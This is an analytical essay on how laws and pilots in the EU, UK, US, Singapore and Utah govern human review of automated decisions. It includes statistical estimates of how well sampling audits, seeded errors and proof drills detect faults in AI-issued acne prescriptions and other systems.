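In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case in which a lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore still applies when a loan officer signs whatever the score suggests.

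The court gave no percentage for "strongly", and it is hard to see how it could have, because the same override rate can have different causes. Suppose loan officers overturn 2 of every 100 refusals that the software proposes. They may be following it blindly, or the software may be right 98 times in 100. The lender could find out which by seeding the officers' caseload with refusals it knows to be wrong. If they overturn only 2 of every 100 of those too, they are adding almost nothing.

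The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts. Organisations can now make most significant decisions solely by automated means, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

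For many UK decisions, then, a person reviews the case only if somebody asks, and only after the decision has taken effect. This protects only people who know about the decision and have time to object. At Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, claimants who never saw the agency's letters couldn't contest its decisions. Random audits would cover such people too, but the UK articles don't require them.

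### Banks

New York's Part 504 comes closest to requiring a test of the whole path. It covers the software that state-regulated banks and money transmitters use to detect money laundering. Each institution must document its detection rules, thresholds and underlying assumptions, and keep checking that they are still relevant. It must also test the system end to end before and after it goes live, including, where relevant, the input data, the logic of the rules and the output. The board or a senior officer must certify compliance by 15 April each year.

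Part 504 lets institutions set their own alert thresholds but requires them to design the thresholds to detect suspicious activity. That makes it hard to justify a limit based on how many alerts the staff can handle, which is how U.S. Bank set its limits. The regulation also requires qualified staff and written procedures for investigating alerts. It doesn't require institutions to test how often investigators dismiss alerts they should have reported.

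Federal guidance has moved the other way. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other banking regulators, replaced guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. It recommends that banks validate a model before first use, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and act when errors exceed the bank's own performance thresholds. Regulators won't criticise a bank for ignoring the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

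The guidance also leaves out much of a modern escalation path. It excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly, and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. Suppose a bank has a language model read loan documents, a trained classifier score each reading, and a fixed cut-off route the doubtful ones to a person. Only the classifier seems clearly within scope. The Federal Reserve expects a bank's general risk management to cover whatever the guidance leaves out, but that expectation gives an examiner little to check.

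### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework deals with escalation more directly than the binding laws do. It recommends that organisations choose checkpoints where an agent needs human approval, such as before payments, permanent deletions and other high-stakes or irreversible steps. Unusual behaviour can also trigger a review, and users can set their own limits, such as a maximum purchase size.

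The framework also recommends training reviewers to recognise common failures and regularly auditing whether human oversight is effective. It is the only one of the six sets of rules that calls for evidence about the reviewers. It doesn't prescribe a method, so an organisation could describe either weekly tests with seeded errors or an annual meeting as an audit.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah has tried something more specific. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI issues initial prescriptions for acne treatments. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the software proposes a treatment. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the company's three stages:

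- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
- Up to the 500th patient, the software issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

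To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Even if each earlier stage lasts only its minimum length, the last stage can't begin before 28 December.

The first stage escalates every prescription. The second applies every prescription automatically and audits them all afterwards, so a physician may find a mistake after the patient has already used the cream for a week. In the third stage, most prescriptions get no review.

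The table shows what the reviews could detect, assuming that physicians recognise every unsuitable prescription, that the sample is random and that the state would treat more than 5% disagreement as an alarm. It uses 400 patients for the second stage, though KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes that stage as covering about 500 more. The third stage depends on how many prescriptions Nolla issues, so the table uses two invented volumes.

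| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3, 200 a month | Stage 3, 1,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 100 | 400 | 20 a month | 100 a month |
| Chance of an alarm if 10% are unsuitable | 94% | over 99.9% | 61% | 94% |
| Chance of an alarm if 2% are unsuitable | 1.5% | almost none | 6% | 1.5% |
| Chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of cases | 63% | 98% | 18% | 63% |
| Highest rate still plausible if reviews find no fault | 3.0% | 0.7% | 13.9% | 3.0% |

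The first stage is good at stopping bad systems but less good at telling borderline ones from acceptable ones. Software that physicians disagree with 8% of the time would have about an 18% chance of passing, and software with exactly 5% disagreement would have a nearly 40% chance of failing. The second stage distinguishes between them much better, and software with 8% disagreement would have only about a 1.3% chance of passing it.

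Rare harm is harder to detect. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, the first 500 patients would include no such case about 61% of the time. Two physicians also approve every treatment in the first stage, so an absence of harm would reflect their checks as well as the software.

Suppose that in the third stage Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, one of which is dangerous. The sample has a 10% chance of including it, so finding the first one would take ten months on average, and the pilot lasts only twelve. Reports of side effects are likely to matter more than the sample. Patients have weekly check-ins, according to KSL, and can message a physician at any time.

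A fixed percentage is also an odd way to set the sample size, because 10% is too few in a slow month and may be more than necessary in a busy one. Sampling sixty a month or 10%, whichever is larger, would avoid the weakness shown in the third column.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the physicians recognise the software's mistakes. Suppose 15% of its prescriptions are unsuitable, and physicians who can see its recommendation notice a third of them. They would then disagree with 5% of prescriptions, and the software would pass the first stage about 62% of the time. The stages that ABC News describes don't test how many mistakes physicians miss. Physicians could test this by writing their own prescriptions for some patients before seeing the software's.

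The design limits some of the risk, because the software can prescribe only topical treatments and anything else goes to a clinician. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, also told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but he gave no error rate.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the safety protocol binding, and any change to it needs written approval from all parties. The agreement bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical or medical harm caused by the software. It also provides for outside auditors, vetted by the office, to use anonymised patient data for statistical validation. The state waives certain rules for a year but doesn't endorse the product. Under the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, staff expect companies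 to report publicly which phase a pilot is in and when it moved to a new phase.

An earlier Utah pilot shows that the evidence from human review depends on what the regulator counts. Software from the company Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for 192 drugs since January 2026. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes physician review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If physicians find no mistakes in 250 renewals of one class, the error rate for that class is probably below 1.2%. But if the 250 patients are spread over all 192 drugs, physicians could review only one or two renewals of each, which is almost no evidence about any single drug.

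Despite the staged review, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending that pilot in April, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a renewal meets the standard of care. For the acne pilot, the state included board members in the planning.

### Proving oversight with drills

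Utah's reviews check whether the software's decisions are right. A regulator may also want to know whether an organisation can show how it reached a decision. Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on the governance of large software systems, proposes a test of this in *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (The Regulatory Review, March 2026). In a proof drill, staff from several departments reconstruct one recent case from records within a set time. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point, adjusted according to the risk.

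The file needs four kinds of record. For the plumber's invoice, the first would be a dated trail showing the scan, the reading of $7,840, the score of 62, the clerk's correction and the payment. The second would show what was running that day, including the model version, its instructions and the cut-off of 80, and who approved any recent change. The third would trace the inputs that shaped the result, such as the supplier's bank details, to their sources. The fourth would name the person responsible for the review and list what they checked and what the company changed afterwards.

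An outsider should be able to follow the file from start to finish. If the company can't produce it in time, Bouzoukas would treat that as a sign of a weak control rather than proof of wrongdoing. Somebody then has to fix the gap and repeat the drill.

A drill would probably have exposed Michigan's problem quickly, because anyone asked to show who had reviewed a fraud finding would have found the word "batch" and a time late in the evening. Drills are also cheap, and a regulator can request one without auditing the whole system.

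A single drill is weak evidence about how often things go wrong. If 10% of cases have missing records, one drill has a 90% chance of picking a complete case, and twelve monthly drills have about a 72% chance of finding at least one gap. The regulator should choose the case at random, because an organisation that picks its own tends to pick one it knows is complete. A complete file can still record a wrong decision, such as a clerk's approval of the $7,840, so drills can't replace seeded errors and audits.

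### Should the rules set the numbers?

The best argument for setting thresholds in law is that an organisation counts its own losses and may ignore other people's. Suppose a benefits agency pays $4 for a review, and a wrongful refusal costs the agency $50 in appeals and the claimant $2,000. By Chow's rule, the agency would refuse a claim without review whenever it was at least 92% sure the refusal was correct. If it also counted the claimant's loss, it would need to be at least 99.8% sure. Testing would not close that gap, because the agency would be testing against a threshold that leaves out the claimant's loss.

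Experience in other fields also supports firm rules on practice and testing. According to Gan and Gan, American reactor operators take a yearly test, and those who miss their required shifts must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. Aviation regulators were less strict about manual flying. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots practise it. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots kept the skill and was poorly placed to tell how often they used it.

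The argument for letting each organisation set its own numbers is that no single number suits them all. The same confidence cut-off can automate most of one system's work and almost none of another's, so a cut-off fixed by law would be useless for one of them. A fixed accuracy target works a little better across systems, but 95% agreement with physicians may be acceptable for acne cream and would be alarming for insulin. The Federal Reserve gives a similar reason for its light approach, saying that the same model can carry different risks at different banks.

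Required tests can also be a heavy burden for small organisations. An organisation that handles 400 cases a year would need 299 graded cases to rule out a 1% error rate, which is equal to about three-quarters of its annual caseload.

Liability can also make an organisation count other people's losses. Nolla faces it under Utah's ban on disclaiming liability for medical harm, and British card issuers face it through their duty to refund customers. Liability works less well when victims don't know an error has occurred, or when each loss is too small to sue over.

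Much of the disagreement goes away if the law requires organisations to measure their errors but lets them choose the cut-off. Each organisation would write down its limit on the released error rate, check it with a random audit sample, test its reviewers with seeded errors, and show the results to the regulator. Part 504 already requires documented thresholds and end-to-end testing, and clinical laboratories must retest their release rules every year. Where the harm falls mainly on outsiders, as with benefits or credit, the regulator should also set the limit, because the organisation's own choice is least trustworthy in those cases.
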